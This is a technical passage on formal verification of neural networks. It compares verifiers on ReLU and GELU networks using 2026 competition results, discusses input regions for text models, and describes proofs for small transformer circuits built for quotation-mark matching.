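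Training could easily explain differences as large as those in these comparisons. Xiao and colleagues kept ReLU throughout, and their training steps still raised the share of MNIST images proved robust from 19% to 94%. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of queries for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested at a radius of 2/255, but on only 1.3% for a classifier of the same design tested at 8/255. The larger region was easier to handle because each classifier had undergone certified training for its own radius. Training for the larger radius also reduced accuracy, to 57% compared with 84% for the first classifier.

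The evidence therefore doesn't show how much faster a verifier would be on a ReLU network than on a GELU network trained in the same way. ReLU probably has an advantage when branching is needed and few neurons are unstable. Researchers could measure the difference directly by fine-tuning two copies of a trained GELU classifier, one with GELU and one with ReLU, and running α,β-CROWN on both with the same unfiltered images.

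### The state of verification in 2026

The 2026 competition shows what current verifiers can do with ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, a new verifier, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8.

The overall figure looks better than it should because the benchmarks vary a lot in difficulty. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then computes bounds without branching, settled 1,551 queries, two thirds of them by finding counterexamples. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Bounding without branching also works on smooth networks, so ReLU's special structure isn't needed for the queries SuperSimple can prove.

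The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the main image benchmarks and on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions.

| Benchmark | Time per query | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Networks with certified training | 6 min on average | 27 | 11 | 22 |
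| VGG-16 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The benchmark designers excluded easy queries from the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets, and Kaulen chose 36 of the 60 certified-training queries from those that had taken α,β-CROWN more than 100 seconds. These rates therefore understate how often the verifier would succeed on an average image. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) criticizes earlier competitions for mostly using easier queries, which verifiers could solve within tens of seconds. Branch-and-bound looks very efficient on such queries because it can discard every branch early.

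On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries. No other tool reported nearly as many. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not expose false proofs, because its designers had removed nearly all queries with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so its perfect score needs checking.

Piecewise-linear networks can also be hard to verify. The traffic-sign benchmark uses networks whose activations output only −1 or 1. These activations are piecewise linear like ReLU, except that they have jumps. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples in 45 queries, but no tool proved any property.

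### Network size and input region

α,β-CROWN proved all of the queries on VGG-16 but only 62% of those on the vision transformers, even though VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, about 1,900 times as many. The transformers have only two or three layers, and their queries allow every pixel to change by up to 1/255. The transformers also contain softmax and products, but differences in the input regions explain much of the gap.

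In the VGG-16 benchmark, the regions allow changes to anything from one randomly chosen pixel to all 150,528 input values. VGG-16's first layer applies 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels, at 224 × 224 positions. One pixel affects at most 9 of those positions, so at most 576 of the layer's roughly 3.2 million neurons can vary. The verifier therefore starts with a small problem, although the affected area grows in later layers. A proof for a one-pixel region does not cover slight changes to the whole image.

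Low-dimensional inputs have a similar effect. One benchmark contains ReLU networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools settled all 32 of its queries. A verifier can divide a two-dimensional input region into small boxes on which most neurons are stable. This is impractical for an image with thousands of pixels.

The radius matters for the same reason. Bunel and colleagues varied the radius on the same network in a test set, and found that difficulty depends on the radius as well as the network's size. For GELU networks with four layers of 100 neurons, GenBaB's branching added 38 proofs at a radius of 1/255, 26 at 2/255 and only 1 at 8/255.

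A useful claim about scale has to include the network, the number of inputs that can change, the size of the change and the time limit. In the competition, verifiers worked on ReLU residual networks with about 20 layers when every pixel could change slightly. The GELU network of comparable type that Shi and colleagues verified had six layers. This difference may reflect which networks researchers chose to test, since most verifier development has focused on ReLU.

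### What conversion can buy

Converting a small plain network to ReLU gives an engineer a wider choice of verifiers. In the 2026 competition, Bright supported only ReLU, and PyRAT's branching on neurons was designed for ReLU networks. Conversion also guarantees an eventual answer and lets the engineer remove a neuron's error with one split.

The likely saving in solver time depends on what limits the original proof. Conversion can save little if bounds alone already prove most properties of the GELU network. If the verifier spends its time repeatedly splitting neurons, conversion could save a lot, but only if most ReLUs turn out to be stable. With thousands of unstable ReLUs, both versions may time out. In Xiao and colleagues' ReLU classifiers, the large savings came from sparse weights and the stability loss, so training for verification is likely to save more time than changing the activation.

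Verifying the smooth network directly is better when that network has to stay in use, because the proof applies to it without a bound on how far it differs from a ReLU version. Direct verification also avoids the accuracy lost in conversion. It also suits small input regions, because GELU is nearly linear over a narrow range.

Conversion to ReLU also cannot help when the property being checked itself contains smooth nonlinear functions. One competition benchmark tests whether a network's plan for running a power grid obeys the laws of electricity. The network already uses ReLU, but the constraints contain sines, squares and products. On the 2023 version, Shi and colleagues proved 16 of 23 properties without branching and 22 with GenBaB, and an attack refuted the remaining one.

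For most small networks, it makes sense to try GenBaB first. It takes a minute or two to set up, and five minutes per query was enough for many of the proofs above, whereas conversion requires fine-tuning and a new round of tests. The queries that remain undecided can then be used to judge whether converting the network would help enough to justify the work.

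## Converted transformers in exact solvers

No one seems to have published an experiment that used an exact verifier on a relufied language model. The closest results involve ReLU transformers in an inexact verifier, a tiny transformer in an exact solver, and a GPT-2-sized model with a fixed list of prompts.

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes its work as the first to use a complete solver-based verifier on text, but the network it verified was a small ReLU classifier with 128 hidden neurons. A separate language model, which the proof did not cover, first turned each sentence into a list of numbers. The paper's survey of earlier work lists transformers of about a million parameters among the models with guarantees that hold with certainty. Only randomised smoothing, which adds noise to a model and gives guarantees that hold with high probability, had reached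 a billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on models including a TinyBERT with ReLU. BERT uses GELU, so this may be a converted model, but they do not explain where the ReLUs came from. Either way, BuFFeT is inexact. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies abstract interpretation, a family of enclosure methods, to transformers, and these methods are also inexact.

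### How many gates a query can involve

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 gates, or 352,256 gates per token and about 35 million for a 100-token prompt. If 1% of those were unstable, a solver would need to branch on about 350,000. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues' least verifiable MNIST classifier had about 1,500 unstable neurons, and the solver took 50 minutes per image.

The number of gates that can vary depends heavily on which token changes. Each position in Llama attends only to itself and earlier positions, so changing a token cannot affect any gate at an earlier position. If only the last of the 100 tokens can change, at most 352,256 gates can vary, and 1% of them is about 3,500, not far above the 2,500 binary variables that Liao and colleagues needed for their one-layer transformer. But a verifier would first have to prove that the other 99% are stable, and bounds that pass through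 32 layers would probably be too wide for that.

Products in attention are a bigger obstacle than the gates. In every layer, each pair of tokens requires 4,096 multiplications of a query entry by a key entry. A 100-token prompt has 5,050 pairs, so the 32 layers contain about 660 million of these products. That is 19 times the number of gates, and conversion to ReLU removes none of them. Changing only the last token helps here too, because all earlier keys are then constants and only 131,072 products have two varying factors.

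An exact solver, when it finishes, gives information that enclosures cannot. Liao and colleagues compared transformers with similar-sized networks without attention, on 100 test cases each. The solver proved all 100 cases robust at a radius of 0.01 for the networks without attention, but only 69 for the transformers, although the transformers were generally more accurate. For the other 31 cases, a wrong prediction was possible at an average distance of 0.0041.

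### Choosing an input region for text

A language model looks up each token's embedding in a table, which has 32,000 rows in Llama 2. Unlike a slightly altered image, which is still an image, a slightly altered embedding usually matches no token. An engineer can define an input region as a list of prompts, a set of allowed word substitutions, or a box or ball around the embeddings.

With a list of prompts, every input is real text, but an exact verifier adds little because running the model on each prompt shows which answer scores highest, whatever the activation function. Even allowing any last token takes only 32,000 runs. Two free tokens take about a billion runs and three take 33 trillion, so an exact verifier becomes useful only when several tokens can vary, and the number of varying gates and products grows then too.

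Word substitutions can produce far more sentences than anyone could run. If each of 20 words has five allowed versions, there are about 95 trillion sentences. A mixed-integer program can still describe them compactly. For one word with candidate embeddings e₁ to e₅, the constraints are

x = b₁e₁ + … + b₅e₅,  b₁ + … + b₅ = 1,  bₖ ∈ {0, 1}

These constraints are exact and can be added directly to the ReLU encoding. When the solver relaxes them, the b's become fractions and x becomes a blend of words, so the solver may have to branch on words as well as neurons.

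For a single attention head, substitutions are much easier to handle than boxes. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, considers a head's output along one chosen direction. If token j has attention score sⱼ and contributes the value hⱼ, the output exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) · (hⱼ − λ) > 0

If the word that supplies the query is fixed, each term depends on only one word, so a solver can find the best substitute for each word separately and search over λ to get the exact worst case. If the query word can change too, the solver repeats the calculation for each of its candidates. Ten words with five candidates each give 9.8 million possible sentences, but the solver needs to compute only about 230 terms for each value of λ.

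This shortcut does not extend to a whole transformer. After the first attention layer, each token's vector depends on several words, so the substitutions no longer act separately.

Ataei proves that finding the worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard even with only two tokens, if one of them supplies the query and both vary in boxes. When the score between them can vary by a moderate amount, no polynomial-time method can always estimate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from multiplying a varying query by a varying key, which a relufied model still does. Softmax is not the cause, because the problem becomes easy when the scores themselves vary in a box.

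Casadio and colleagues measured how much real text such boxes contain, using medical questions and questions that ask whether the user is talking to a robot. They drew regions around the embedded questions, generated reworded versions, and counted how many fell inside. Of the verifiers ERAN and Marabou, only Marabou is exact.

| Questions and region | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | Rewordings inside |
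|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, cubes of radius 0.005 | 88.67% | Not reported | 1.95% |
| Robot, cubes of radius 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot, boxes around word changes | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Medical, cubes of radius 0.005 | 97.86% | Not reported | 0.09% |
| Medical, cubes of radius 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical, boxes around reworded sentences | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

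The proof results are excellent for the smallest cubes, but those cubes contain almost no new sentences. Boxes fitted around actual rewordings do better than cubes of radius 0.05 on both proofs and new sentences contained. The last column overstates what the proofs cover because it includes sentences in regions that neither verifier could prove.

The table also contains some evidence in favor of exact verification for ReLU networks. On the medical cubes of radius 0.05, Marabou verified more than seven times as many regions as ERAN did for the same network. That network had only one hidden layer, so the result may not carry over to transformers.

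A region can also contain sentences that don't belong there. When Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to reword a question about whether the chatbot was human, one of the results was only a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If that sentence's embedding lies inside the region, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their BuFFeT tests, where a ball around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful words.

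### Building a circuit that a solver can check

The largest model in this line of work comes from *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, which Neel Somani published in July 2026. Somani verifies *circuits* instead of whole models. A circuit consists of a few components and the connections, or edges, between them, with all other contributions set to zero. In the main task, the circuit must choose a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one. The proof compares only the scores of those two tokens and covers four properties:

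- The circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program on every prompt.
- Changes to irrelevant text do not affect the choice.
- Deleting any edge changes the choice on at least one prompt.
- Small changes to the final hidden vector do not affect the choice.

Somani began with a model of about 8,000 parameters, using 128 prompts for quotes and 128 for brackets. A solver verified all four properties for a quote circuit with three edges and a bracket circuit with six. In a retrained copy, the verifier could not prove or disprove robustness on half the prompts, even for changes of 0.001, because BandNorm, the piecewise linear normalisation, was operating too close to one of its kinks. Removing normalisation fixed this and cut the encoding of a five-edge quote circuit from about 113,000 to 66,000 constraints per edge. A later circuit, in which small programs replaced the attention heads,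 needed 31,000.

Direct encodings were intractable at GPT-2 scale because of the products in attention, so Somani changed the model. The model appears to have used LeakyReLU and sparsemax from the start of pretraining, so this was not a relufication. After training, Somani changed only the normalisation and, later, two attention heads. LeakyReLU did not measurably increase the loss, which was 3.1969, compared with 3.1973 for a model with sparsemax and GELU.

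To remove normalisation, Somani fine-tuned the model for 5,000 steps on about 1.3 billion tokens, gradually replacing the input-dependent standard deviation in each of the 25 normalisations with a fixed number. The resulting linear maps could then be merged into the next weight matrices. The loss ended at 3.2056, the rise of 0.0087 mentioned earlier. The comparison model did not receive the extra training, so removing normalisation may have raised the loss by somewhat more than this.

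Somani then searched for small circuits that were correct on every prompt. Each round selected circuits on one set of prompts and tested them on new ones.

| Prompts for selection | New prompts | Quotes correct | Brackets correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The final quote circuit had 17 edges and made one mistake. The final bracket circuit made none, but it had 340 edges and kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly simplified the model. Both tasks require finding an opening mark and copying its type, so the difference probably reflects how the model distributes the two behaviours across its components rather than how difficult the tasks are.

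After these failures, Somani built a circuit instead of looking for one. The proof's domain was the 1,280 prompts from the last round, which left none for testing generalisation. Somani replaced two attention heads with small programs that had fixed attention patterns. Fine-tuning the whole model restored the correct answers, but removing both programs afterwards changed none of the model's choices, so the programs were not needed.

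The model already had most of this backup route. Before any program was installed, removing the two heads still left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct. Somani therefore froze all other weights and trained only the matrices with which the program heads read and write values. This training cannot create a new bypass, because with the two heads removed, the model is identical to the one before training. All 1,280 answers were correct afterwards, and perplexity on web text rose from 24.67 to 25.57. The final circuit needed only one of the two heads:

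embedding → first feed-forward layer → program head → scores of the two quotation marks

### A proof without unstable neurons

Building the direct encoding of the final circuit took about 494 seconds for one prompt, so all 1,280 would take about a week. A faster method checked all four properties on every prompt in 67 seconds. Because each prompt is fixed, every pre-activation is a known fraction with a known sign, and each LeakyReLU becomes linear. The circuit then reduces to two numbers, one score for each quotation mark, so the solver does not need to search.

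Only the robustness property covers a continuous region, and its perturbation enters after the last LeakyReLU. From there, a linear map turns the hidden vector into scores. The calculation is then the same as in the exact stability test for a first-layer neuron. If u and v are the weight vectors for the correct and incorrect quotation marks, and the lead is the difference between their scores, the circuit is robust up to

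radius = lead / ‖u − v‖₁

The radius was between 0.0151 and 0.0364 on the 1,280 prompts, above the target of 0.01.

The proof therefore never requires checking whether a neuron is stable. Nearly the same steps could work for a GELU circuit, with very tight numerical bounds in place of exact fractions. The result shows that removing normalisation and fixing the attention pattern make a proof simple, but it is not evidence that ReLU makes a transformer easier to verify.

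With the attention pattern fixed and normalisation gone, the final circuit is a network with one hidden layer of 3,072 LeakyReLU neurons per token. A modest change to the experiment, applying the perturbation at the embeddings instead, could make some of these neurons unstable. Researchers could then use a verifier to compare LeakyReLU with GELU on the same circuit. Box regions would still include meaningless inputs, but limiting the perturbation to allowed word substitutions would avoid this problem.

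Somani states most of the limits. The proof covers a modified circuit with the rest of the model switched off, and the full model's agreement on the 1,280 prompts was checked by running it. The proof does not extend to other prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside the list. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, although the scores differed from the ordinary software's by at most about 10⁻⁸. There is no proof for brackets at this scale.

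### A small ReLU network as a stand-in

Somani's other method leaves the original circuit unchanged. It trains a small ReLU network to imitate the circuit on a limited set of abstract inputs, then proposes a short program to explain what the circuit does. A solver searches for an input on which the program and the ReLU network disagree. This is a form of distillation in which the student, the ReLU network, is used only for the proof.

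Somani applied the method to two circuits from earlier work on transformers with very few nonzero weights. In both cases, the program proposed as an explanation of the circuit matched every example in the dataset. For the bracket-counting circuit, the solver proved that the program and the ReLU network agree on the whole domain. For the quote-tracking circuit, it found a counterexample consisting of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. On this input, the circuit and the ReLU network both chose a single quotation mark, while the program chose a double one.

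The proof about a distilled ReLU network applies to the original circuit only if the two match on the whole domain, which Somani checks on a finite set of inputs. But anyone who can run the circuit on every input can also compare it with the program directly, without the ReLU network. Using the network would save work on a domain too large to list, but an engineer would then need another way to prove that it matches the circuit.
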